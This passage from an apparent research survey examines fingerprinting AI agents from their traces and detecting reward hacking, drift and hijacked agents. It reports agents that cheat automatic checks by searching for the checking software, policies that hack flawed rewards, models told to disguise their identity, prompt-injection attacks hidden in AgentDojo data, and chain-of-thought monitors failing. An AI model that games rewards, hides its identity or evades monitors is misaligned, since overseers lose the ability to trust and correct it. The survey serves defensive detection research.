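| RECOVER | Run the tests, fix a function that recognises even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The first test run works normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
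| RESOLVE | Trim usernames and make them lower case, without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test contradicts the instructions |

**2. Collect a sample.** The agent attempts each of the six versions in a fresh session. The six trajectories together make one sample.

LIDAR extracts 272 numerical features from the sample. Of these, 144 are specific to one version of a task, such as whether the agent looked for the cause of the temporary error or just tried again. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations, across the six trajectories, of measures such as how often the agent reads files or repeats an action. LIDAR keeps the results for A and B in each pair separate, because subtracting them would give zero both for an agent that tests its work in both versions and for one that tests in neither.

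**4. Compare the sample with each known model.** Wang and colleagues collected 15 reference samples per model in each harness. That is far too few to learn how 272 features vary together for one model, so LIDAR estimates this variation from all the models' samples combined. Each model's reference is a Gaussian mixture with one component per reference sample. If x is a reference sample and μ is the model's average, the component's centre is

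μ + 0.25 · (x − μ)

so LIDAR moves every centre three quarters of the way towards the average. The score of a new sample under a model with n reference samples is

score = ln[(1/n) · Σ exp(−dᵢ²/8)], over the components i = 1, …, n

where dᵢ is the distance from the new sample to centre i, relative to the usual variation between samples from one model. If the sample is at distance 2 from all of one model's centres and 6 from all of another's, the scores are −0.5 and −4.5. The evidence then favours the first model by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

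**5. Decide whether to accept the best match.** Some known model always gets the highest score, even if the true model isn't among the known ones. A separate detector therefore checks how good the best match is and how far ahead of the others it is. If the match is too weak, the detector returns "unknown".

LIDAR's design closely follows speaker verification. It has an enrolment stage, a claimed identity, a reference for every enrolled model and a threshold for accepting a match. Giving every agent the same tasks is like asking every speaker to read the same sentence. The main difference is that Reynolds and colleagues used a background model to handle unenrolled speakers, whereas LIDAR trains its detector on samples from models outside the reference set.

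### How well LIDAR identifies models

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, in three harnesses.

| Harness | Accuracy on known models | Best rival method | Known samples accepted and identified | Unknown samples wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 77.08% | 75.83% | 15.00% | 80.42% |
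| OpenHands | 98.89% | 81.25% | 70.83% | 11.67% | 79.58% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 66.67% | 72.96% | 12.33% | 80.32% |

The best competing method in every harness was a version of *Model Equality Testing*, which compares text outputs. Wang and colleagues had to adapt it for identification. The mini-swe-agent result is probably the fairest guide to LIDAR's accuracy on known models, because the researchers chose LIDAR's settings on the other two harnesses and didn't change them for this one.

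The last three columns come from a harder test. For OpenCode and OpenHands, Wang and colleagues put 16 models in the reference set, used four others to train the detector, and kept the last four for the final test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of known samples that LIDAR both accepted and identified correctly and the share of unknown samples that it rejected. The four test models all came from families in the reference set, which makes them hard to recognise as new, but four models are too few to show how well the detector would handle unknown models in general.

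An accuracy of 80% also limits LIDAR's usefulness for auditing. In OpenCode, about 24 out of 100 honest services would fail to get a correct match on their first sample. Repeating the test would help if the errors were random, but not if LIDAR kept failing on the same models. Wang and colleagues cut wrong acceptances to 2.5% by changing how they divided the detector's calibration data, but the share of known samples correctly accepted then fell to about 59%.

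### What LIDAR relies on

To find out which parts of LIDAR matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and averaged the results over OpenCode and OpenHands. The full method scored 95.14%.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the averages and standard deviations | 93.47% |
| Only the features tied to a task version | 87.08% |
| Without VERIFY | 92.36% |
| Without RECOVER | 91.67% |
| Without RESOLVE | 88.19% |
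| Version A of each task only | 87.92% |
| Version B of each task only | 90.56% |
| Nine reference samples per model instead of 15 | 93.99% |

RESOLVE contributed most, so how an agent handles contradictory instructions seems fairly distinctive. But dropping a task, or dropping version A or B, also leaves less data, so the experiment doesn't show that pairs of tasks work better than six unrelated ones.

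The Gaussian mixture adds little, since a standard classifier with a single centre per model scored 94.58%. The method's performance seems to come mostly from the tasks and features, so someone applying it to checkpoints could start with the simpler classifier.

The evidence is spread over many habits. In a typical correct identification, it took 25 groups of features to account for 80% of the evidence in OpenCode and 31 in OpenHands. On the VERIFY task, for example, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after changing it, while MiniMax M3 ran the tests without being asked. This spread probably makes the fingerprint harder to disguise by changing one habit. Telling six of the models to hide their identity left accuracy at 100% in OpenCode and lowered it from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent. Wang and colleagues did not test a model trained to imitate another, or a service that switches models partway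 through a task.

Collecting reference data is a bigger obstacle for anyone with many checkpoints. Fifteen samples per checkpoint require 90 agent runs, so 100 checkpoints in one harness would require 9,000.

### ProcGrep and the habits of older agents

LIDAR needs an auditor to run special tasks, but Oderinwale's tool, ProcGrep, works on existing traces. It compares ten agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, using public records of about 300 attempts for most agents.

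A classifier identified which agent produced an unseen trace 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. The chance figure is one in nine, although the study lists ten agents. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when no bug appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier was not just memorising how agents handled particular bugs.

Some agents have obvious habits. For example, 60% of Claude 4's transitions were from reading one file to reading another. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest to identify, and the most distinctive transition for both was creating a file and then editing it.

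The classifier's overall accuracy partly reflects differences between the agents' harnesses. Seven of the ten agents ran in the SWE-agent harness, and the other three each ran in a different one. Two of those three harnesses, Agentless and Moatless, restrict what the model can do, and the classifier recognised their agents almost perfectly. If it was always right about these two agents in a nine-way test with equal numbers of traces per agent, its accuracy on the other seven in that test was about 82%.

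Oderinwale also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' distributions of actions, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit.

| Comparison | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|
| A model and a student trained on its traces | 0.250 |
| Models of the same family, different generations | 0.518 |
| One model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

Changing the harness changed the agent's behaviour about as much as moving to another generation of the same model family. The last row appears to come from only one pair, Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent and in Agentless. Agentless takes the model through a fixed procedure of 13 steps, so two ordinary harnesses might produce much more similar behaviour. The first row also comes from a single pair.

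The teacher and student are probably close because the student learned by copying the teacher's traces and both ran in SWE-agent. Their closeness also suggests that a service would be harder to catch if it replaced a model with a cheaper one trained on that model's traces than if it used an unrelated model.

None of the models is newer than Claude 4, from 2025, so their particular habits are mostly of historical interest. Those habits also changed quickly, from an average of 17 steps per bug for Claude 3 Opus to 65 for Claude 4, so a set of references would need new traces with every release.

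### Browser agents and the harness confound

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) studied what a website can learn about the agents that visit it. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, while a script recorded every click, scroll and key press. From each visit they calculated 41 features, such as the number of clicks and the average pause between actions.

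The paper's headline F1 score of 96% is for the model that was easiest to identify, on one set of tasks. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's visits and rarely attributes other models' visits to it. Averaged over all 14 models, F1 ranged from 73% to 79% across the four sets of tasks, still far above chance.

Pauses between actions were the most informative features but the easiest to disrupt. Adding random delays sharply reduced the scores. A classifier trained on delayed visits recovered most of the loss by relying more on other features, such as where the agent clicked.

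Pauses also depend on the software and hardware running the model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues moved three models to different serving software, F1 was about 0.84, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for a classifier trained on both kinds of software. A faster server might therefore look like a new model, though they did not vary the hardware. LIDAR avoids this problem by leaving out response times.

Much bigger losses came from changing the harness, the task or the prompt.

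| Change between training and testing | Models | F1 without the change | F1 with the change | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Different website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| Different tasks on the same website | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Different prompt | 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The classifier did no better than guessing when the agents ran in a new harness. A new prompt that only told the agents to follow a standard shopping procedure halved its score. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the classifier identified Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 of 97% when it had trained on similar questions, but only 2% when it had trained on the other set.

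The models' habits persisted in all of these cases. Training on visits from both harnesses brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81, and training on the new prompt raised it to 0.96. But each fingerprint describes a model in a particular harness, with a particular prompt and kind of task.

This is a serious confound for anyone looking for drift, because developers often update the model, the prompt and the tools together. If the fingerprint changes after such an update, any of them could be the cause. The most direct way to separate these causes is to run the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old harness, and compare both with the original agent.

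LIDAR deals with the confound by keeping separate references for each harness. This works when the customer runs the harness, but Wang and colleagues have not tested it on services that hide the harness.

The browser classifier also has trouble with unfamiliar models. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data. When Lugoloobi and colleagues left it out, the detector for unknown models did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. A model that is easy to identify among known models may therefore still be hard to recognise as new.

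### Tracking an agent as it changes

The testing tool AgentAssay (Bhardwaj, 2026) compares versions of the same agent. Developers usually test a new version by checking whether it still completes its tasks. Bhardwaj argues that this wastes most of the information in a run. AgentAssay reduces each trace to 14 numbers, including how often the agent uses each tool, how many steps it takes, how it recovers from errors and how much it costs.

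The comparison uses Hotelling's T² test, which measures the gap between two average fingerprints relative to the variation between runs:

T² = [n · m/(n + m)] · (f − g)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (f − g)

Here f and g are the average fingerprints of n runs of the old version and m runs of the new one, and S is the covariance matrix of the fingerprints within each version. Suppose the only feature is the number of tests per task, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs, and the average rises from 2.0 in the old version to 2.5 in the new one. With 50 runs of each version, T² is 25 × 0.25 = 6.25, which is above the 5% threshold of about 3.9. With ten runs of each, T² is 1.25, which is below the threshold of about 4.4.

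Bhardwaj reports that the fingerprint test detected behavioural changes 86% of the time (79% in another passage), while tests based on passing or failing detected none. But Bhardwaj did not deliberately make any agent worse, and every version completed all its tasks, so there was no fall in the pass rate for the pass/fail tests to detect. Without a known change between the two sets of runs, we also can't tell how much of the 86% is detection and how much is false alarms. Bhardwaj plans experiments with deliberate faults.

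The test also compares averages from only about 20 runs, so it would easily miss rare behaviour. If a new version misbehaves in 1% of runs, 20 runs have an 82% chance of containing no example of the misbehaviour.

A different approach is to look at the instructions an agent reads. Many agents use skill files, text files that explain how to do particular tasks and that people or the agents themselves can edit. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) tried to detect edits that make an agent more likely to seek out passwords and other sensitive data.

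One method converts each file to a vector before and after an edit, subtracts one vector from the other, and rescales the result to length 1. A linear model then learns which direction of change corresponds to seeking more data. Tested on 68 edits, each held out of training in turn, the model correctly predicted whether data-seeking increased or decreased for 62 of them (91.2%). A set of keyword rules was correct for 63.2%.

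Leshin and colleagues wrote the edits for the experiment and made the direction of each one clear, so real edits may be harder to judge. A language model, GPT-5.4, classified all 68 correctly when they simply asked it to. The linear model's advantage is that it is fast and always gives the same edit the same score.

The method measures changes in the agent's instructions, not its actions. An agent may ignore a harmful instruction, and it can start misbehaving without any edit to its files. In a trial with a working agent, the highest-scoring edit let the agent set up and log in to remote machines. That edit is worth reviewing, but the developer may have intended it.

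### From telling models apart to detecting a small change

Identifying one model among 24 can be much easier than noticing that one model has changed. Suppose two models differ by four standard deviations on some feature. A threshold halfway between them identifies the right model from a single sample about 98% of the time. If fine-tuning then moves one model by 0.2 standard deviations towards the other, the threshold still identifies it correctly 96% of the time, so the classifier's results barely show the change. Detecting this shift with 90% power at the 5% level would take about 525 samples from each version. If each sample took six runs, as in LIDAR, that would be 3,150 runs per version.

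Training a classifier to identify models can also teach it the wrong features for detecting fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may change something that was the same in all the models in the training data.

The best evidence that traces can show finer differences comes from LIDAR's test of disguised models, which used three successive versions of GLM and three Qwen models. Without the disguise, LIDAR identified 100% of samples in OpenCode and 97.22% in mini-swe-agent, so it can distinguish between releases in the same family. But successive releases usually differ by far more training than neighbouring checkpoints do.

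A test for small changes also needs a noise floor, which *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes to measure by running the same agent again in a fresh session.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) goes further by creating changes of known size. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from 0% to 100%, and asked them about topics such as accepting human oversight. Two samples from an unchanged model showed no difference, as they should, and the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. The fine-tuning changed only some kinds of behaviour, so an overall score would have missed the change.

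One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share of the training advice rose when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on, the usual setting, they showed no effect until that share reached 90%. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have missed most of the drift.

Kaplan's questions were ordinary chat prompts, so the results don't show how sensitive an agent's traces would be. None of the trace studies above included a comparable experiment. LIDAR's tasks would suit one well. A researcher could fine-tune a single model by increasing amounts, keep the harness fixed, and find the smallest amount that changes the fingerprint by more than it varies between repeated samples of the original model.

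## Flagging anomalous and reward-hacking policies

A developer with thousands of checkpoints would like an automatic way to flag the few that misbehave. Usually nobody has examples of the misbehaviour in advance, so the detector has to learn what acceptable policies look like and flag any that differ. It can therefore flag harmless policies that are merely unusual, and miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

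### Reference set, score and threshold

A detector needs a reference set of trusted policies, a score for how unusual a new policy is, and a threshold above which it flags the policy.

The simplest score is the distance from the new policy's fingerprint to the nearest fingerprint in the reference set. It works well when trusted policies solve the task in different ways. If some trusted runs in the fork environment favour room A and others favour room B, a new policy that favours B has a close neighbour, even though it is far from the average fingerprint.

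The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a fingerprint x is from the average m of the reference set, allowing for how the trusted policies vary:

D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (x − m)]

where S is the covariance matrix of the trusted fingerprints. Suppose the features are the number of files an agent reads and the number of steps it takes, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A policy that is 2 above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A policy that is 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of 8.9, because trusted agents that read more files nearly always take more steps.

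*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies this distance to language models. It uses the reward model's internal representation to measure how far a model's responses have moved from those it gave before reinforcement learning. If the original responses follow a Gaussian distribution in that representation, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold for flagging outliers.

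S has no inverse when a fingerprint contains more numbers than there are trusted policies, as with a supervector of 1,536 numbers and 100 policies. The usual remedy is to keep only the main directions in which the trusted policies vary, but this can miss a new kind of behaviour that shows up only in a direction in which they never varied.

A third option is the density ratio, which is how often the new policy visits a state divided by how often the trusted policies do. If the trusted policies spend 0.01% of their time in room C and the new one spends 1%, the ratio there is 100, although the total variation between them is only about 0.01.

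The developer has to set the threshold using trusted policies outside the reference set, since a policy inside the set is at distance zero from itself. If the threshold is the highest score among n held-out policies, another trusted policy of the same kind will exceed it with probability 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires 99 held-out policies and a rate of 0.1% requires 999. These policies must be independent, so 99 checkpoints from a single run are much less useful than 99 policies from separate runs. They should also come from the same stage of training as the new policy, or the detector may flag ordinary learning as anomalous.

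### Ten bad checkpoints among 10,000

Suppose 10 of 10,000 checkpoints are bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad checkpoints with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 bad checkpoints and about 100 good ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

b · d / [b · d + (1 − b) · f]

where b is the share of bad checkpoints, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

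Such a detector can still be useful, because reviewing 109 checkpoints is much less work than reviewing 10,000. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 11 cases out of 12 may stop looking carefully. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms. Alternatively, running a second test with the original error rates on the 109 flagged checkpoints would leave 8 bad checkpoints and one good one, if the two tests' errors are independent. The errors would not be independent if the second test only computed another distance from the same logs.

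The bad checkpoints are unlikely to be independent either. If all ten come from one run and share a shortcut, the detector will probably catch nearly all of them or almost none.

Published results usually report AUC, the probability that a bad policy gets a higher score than a good one. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many bad policies when its false-alarm rate must be low. If the scores of good and bad policies are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half the bad policies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Catching 90% at that rate requires an AUC of about 0.995.

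### The Polynomaly benchmark

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced Polynomaly, the first systematic test of this idea on reward hacking. The benchmark is built from simulations of traffic and the COVID-19 pandemic. Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards, and larger networks often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one.

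Sometimes the change was abrupt. In one simulation, a policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway, and the written reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This let the highway traffic go faster but left the car's passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues call such shifts "phase transitions" and point out that they are hard to predict from earlier trends.

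Polynomaly has 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier than real screening. The detector takes one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour, and classifies each of the others as problematic or not.

The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same state. They measure the gap with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The score is either the average or the range of the gap over the run. The table gives the AUC.

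| Task | Policies | Problematic | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road monitored | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
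| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector had an AUC below 60% on at least one task. These AUCs are also very coarse. The first task has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so an AUC of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly.

Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 score each detector could reach. On the first task, all three reached 0.824. Flagging every policy would give the same score, because seven of the task's ten policies are problematic. About half of all the policies in Polynomaly are problematic, so the benchmark doesn't show how a detector would perform when bad policies are rare.

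With a single trusted policy, a detector also can't learn how much acceptable policies differ from one another. Pan and colleagues did not test a detector that compares the states policies visit. A visitation fingerprint should easily pick up a car that sits on the ramp, as long as the recorded state includes position and speed.

### Detectors since Polynomaly

A larger study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), combined six detectors and applied them to 15 environments and five training algorithms. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

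Two of the six detectors compare the written reward with the true reward, which a developer often can't measure. The detector closest to a behavioural fingerprint learns which actions normally follow each pair of actions, and flags episodes whose sequences are unusually hard to predict. In one passage, the paper describes the 2,156 episodes as free of hacking, so it is unclear what the test set contained.

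*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trains a small network to turn a language-model agent's trajectory into a 128-number vector. The trajectories come from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of attempts at command-line tasks in which some agents cheat the automatic check. Training places two trajectories close together if they have the same labels for whether the agent earned the reward, whether it cheated, and whether its prompt told it to cheat. A simple classifier then predicts cheating from the vector.

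The researchers compared this with large language models that read the whole trajectory and judge it. Hits are the share of cheating attempts caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | AUC with the agent's reasoning | Hits | AUC with commands and outputs only | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.947 | 83% | 0.763 | 23% |
| Language-model judges | 0.947 | 62% | 0.917 | 44% |

Without the agent's reasoning, the small network missed more than three quarters of the cheating, even after training specifically on such data. In the example of 10,000 checkpoints, a detector with these rates would catch two of the ten bad ones and raise 500 false alarms.

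The judges' results suggest that the commands contain more information than the small network extracted. But the comparison favours the judges, who only had to separate cheating attempts from clean attempts by agents never prompted to cheat. The network's test also included agents that were prompted to cheat but did not.

The hacks that the small network detected from commands alone tended to include searches for the program that checks the task. The hacks it missed looked like ordinary work, with the agent listing and reading files. A fingerprint for coding agents should therefore record whether each file the agent reads belongs to the checking software.

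Both versions of the network needed thousands of labelled examples, which a developer looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. All the cheating in the data also came from agents prompted to cheat, and these may behave differently from agents that learned to cheat in training.

Checking the task's result instead of the agent's behaviour can also miss reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, compares a solution's results on visible and hidden tests. Some agents passed the hidden tests without genuinely solving the problem, and others tried to cheat but failed even the visible tests.

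### A theorem about visited states and true reward

The most detailed work on reward hacking and visited states is *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., ICLR 2025). The paper defines reward hacking relative to a base policy that behaves ordinarily. The written reward R̃ must have a positive correlation r with the true reward R over the state-action pairs the base policy visits, and hacking has occurred if optimising R̃ gives a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

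Their Theorem 5.1 limits how badly this can go. For any policy π that visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits,

[J(π, R) − J(base, R)]/σ ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π, R̃) − J(base, R̃)]/σ̃ − √[(1 − r²) · χ²(μ‖μ_base)] )

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and written rewards under the base policy, and μ and μ_base are the two policies' state-action occupancy measures. The left side is the improvement in true reward. The right side is the improvement in written reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy's usual behaviour. The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker.

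For example, let P from the fork environment be the base policy and Q the new one. Suppose the written reward is 1 in room B and 0 elsewhere. If the true reward also depends only on the state, the theorem holds for state distributions. Switching from P to Q raises the average written reward from 0.09 to 0.81, or by 2.52 standard deviations, and the chi-squared divergence is 6.4. With r = 0.9, the penalty is √(0.19 × 6.4) = 1.10, so the true reward must rise by at least (2.52 − 1.10)/0.9, or about 1.6 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the guaranteed rise is about 0.65 standard deviations.

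Laidlaw and colleagues used the theorem to design a training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). A discriminator estimates how much more often the new policy visits each state-action pair than the base policy does, and the method subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward.

### Penalising occupancy instead of actions

They tested the method in four realistic settings. Three are based on the simulations of Pan and colleagues: traffic, the pandemic, and insulin doses for a diabetic patient. The fourth is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences rewards a chatbot's answers. The usual safeguard in RLHF is a KL penalty on changes in the policy's action probabilities.

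The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, and higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Written reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
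| χ² penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. The advantage of penalising occupancy was clearest in the glucose simulation, where the written reward favours spending less on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and these small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions barely increases when this happens, but the occupancy measure changes a great deal.

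In the traffic simulation, the penalty on states alone hardly improved on the base policy and did worse than the penalties on actions. Penalizing states and actions together worked best, but only slightly better than the action penalties. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy penalties helped, but the policy still did far worse than one trained on the true reward.

In the RLHF experiments, the chatbot gives a single answer and has no later states to reach, so penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy. The results therefore can't show which of the two works better, but they favour χ² over KL by a small margin.

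For each kind of penalty, the table uses the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

### From prevention to detection

These experiments test whether a penalty prevents reward hacking during training, not whether anyone could pick out the hacking policies afterwards, and they give no false-alarm rates.

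The policies that hacked their rewards visited states and took actions that were rare under the base policy, so a density ratio should give them high scores. But good policies can get high scores too. In the fork example, Q is far from P by any of the usual distances, yet with r = 0.9 the theorem guarantees that Q is better.

Distance from the trusted policy can even be misleading. If a hacking policy is closer to the trusted policy than a good one is, and also earns more written reward, no distance penalty, however strong, will favour the good policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that keeping a policy close to a trusted one often makes it perform worse than it could.

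Their own method screens individual experiences instead of whole policies. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then scores both using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward. It needs some initial data without reward hacking, so that the agent starts with a sensible estimate.

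A detector could also use a score based on Theorem 5.1, the penalty √[(1 − r²) · χ²] minus the normalised gain in written reward. A score below zero rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, while a score above zero means the policy may be reward hacking and the developer should look more closely. To compute the score, the developer has to estimate r by measuring the true objective on at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

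### Weak points of the theorem

If the new policy visits even one state-action pair that the base policy never visits, the χ² divergence is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that ORPO policies visit such pairs, spending about 0.04% of their time on them in the traffic simulation. Training the discriminator for longer roughly halved that share, which suggests that the original discriminator had not learned the density ratios properly.

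In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator found no unvisited pairs for any policy. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have failed to recognise rare events. A detector that relies on the same kind of network could miss them too.

Their own method, presented at ICLR in 2026, assumes that the true reward is the one under which the current policy does worst, out of all rewards that have correlation r with the written one. It then trains the policy to do as well as possible under that reward. The result resembles ORPO but has a different penalty. In the next table, the base policy has a true reward of zero.

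| Setting | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| RLHF | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method, Max-Min, did much better in the worst case, which it was designed to improve, but its true reward was lower than ORPO's in traffic and RLHF. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO scored slightly below the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In their experiments, ORPO had scored above the base policy.

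Both methods also need a base policy that is already fairly capable. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time in states that only a successful agent reaches, and a much better policy spends nearly all its time there, the χ² divergence is about 1,000. Even with r = 0.9, the written reward would then have to rise by almost 14 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. The estimate of r would also depend on the few times the base policy succeeded.

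An anomaly detector has the same problem when the trusted policies in its reference set are weak, because any much more capable policy will look unusual. The developer can add better policies to the set as training goes on, but someone has to examine them first.

### Detecting hijacked agents

The largest recent test of detection on agent trajectories covers attacks from outside the agent. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel, banking or workplace messages while an attacker hides instructions in the data it reads. AgentDojo then checks the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether each attack succeeded.

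Their detector is a language model that takes as input the trajectory and an "intent profile", a written description of the agent's purpose, its permitted tools and data, and what it must not do. A behavioural fingerprint instead records what the agent has done.

The detector reached an AUC of 94.9% with the profile. The same model scored 89.7% with the agent's raw configuration in place of the profile, and 84.3% with the trajectory alone. AlignmentCheck, an existing tool that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, scored 90.9%.

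The test set contained 97 ordinary runs and 10,439 runs under attack. The attack succeeded in 2,480 of these, so nearly all the negative examples were failed attacks. The test is demanding because failed and successful attacks both contain the attacker's instructions, but it provides little evidence about false alarms in normal use. Even if the detector had raised no alarms on the 97 ordinary runs, its false-alarm rate on such runs could still be as high as 3%.

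The share of bad runs was also much higher than a developer would normally expect. At the standard threshold, the profile-based detector caught 93.3% of successful attacks, and 75.9% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 9% of the other runs. If only 10 of 10,000 runs were bad, it would catch about 9 of them and raise about 900 false alarms. AlignmentCheck caught 91.2% of successful attacks and would raise about 120 false alarms on the same 10,000 runs. Raising the profile-based detector's threshold would reduce its false alarms but make it miss more attacks.

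### Checkpoints trained to hack

A direct test of visitation fingerprints would use checkpoints from a run known to have gone wrong. Golechha and colleagues released a series of such checkpoints from two language models, OLMo and GPT-OSS, that they had deliberately trained to hack their rewards. But no published work appears to have tested visitation fingerprints on these or any other deliberately misaligned checkpoints.

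*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) used the checkpoints to test whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning could detect when a subtle hint had made the model switch to a different software library. For OLMo, the detection rate fell from 75% before the training to 25% at step 1,200, while for GPT-OSS it stayed between 88% and 94%. The samples were small, and detecting the effect of a hint is a different task from recognising a checkpoint that hacks its reward.

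*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) could make a proper test easier. It builds opportunities to cheat into text-based games so that software can check whether the agent took them. A researcher could then measure exactly how often each checkpoint cheats and compare that rate with its anomaly score.

### Finding where a hack began

Once a detector or a person has found a bad checkpoint, the developer will want to know when the problem started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an AI agent searched for the starting point in runs that rewarded answers for meeting written criteria. In its successful searches, the agent sampled checkpoints from the whole run and identified a likely shortcut. It then measured how common the shortcut was at widely spaced checkpoints and closely examined the interval where it became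 more frequent.

If the shortcut never disappears once it has appeared, repeatedly halving the interval would find where it first appeared among 500 checkpoints in about nine steps, with far fewer evaluations than testing every checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show that something had changed, but not when.

The search succeeded in three cases and was borderline in a fourth. The successes mostly involved stock phrases, fixed structures or templates, which are easy to count once someone has noticed them.

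## Misalignment that visitation data does not show

A detector based on visited states can work only if a misaligned policy leaves a different record from a good one. The two records are often the same. The policies may behave identically in every situation the developer tried, or they may differ only in something that wasn't recorded.

### Different goals, same visits

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level, past enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents with the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

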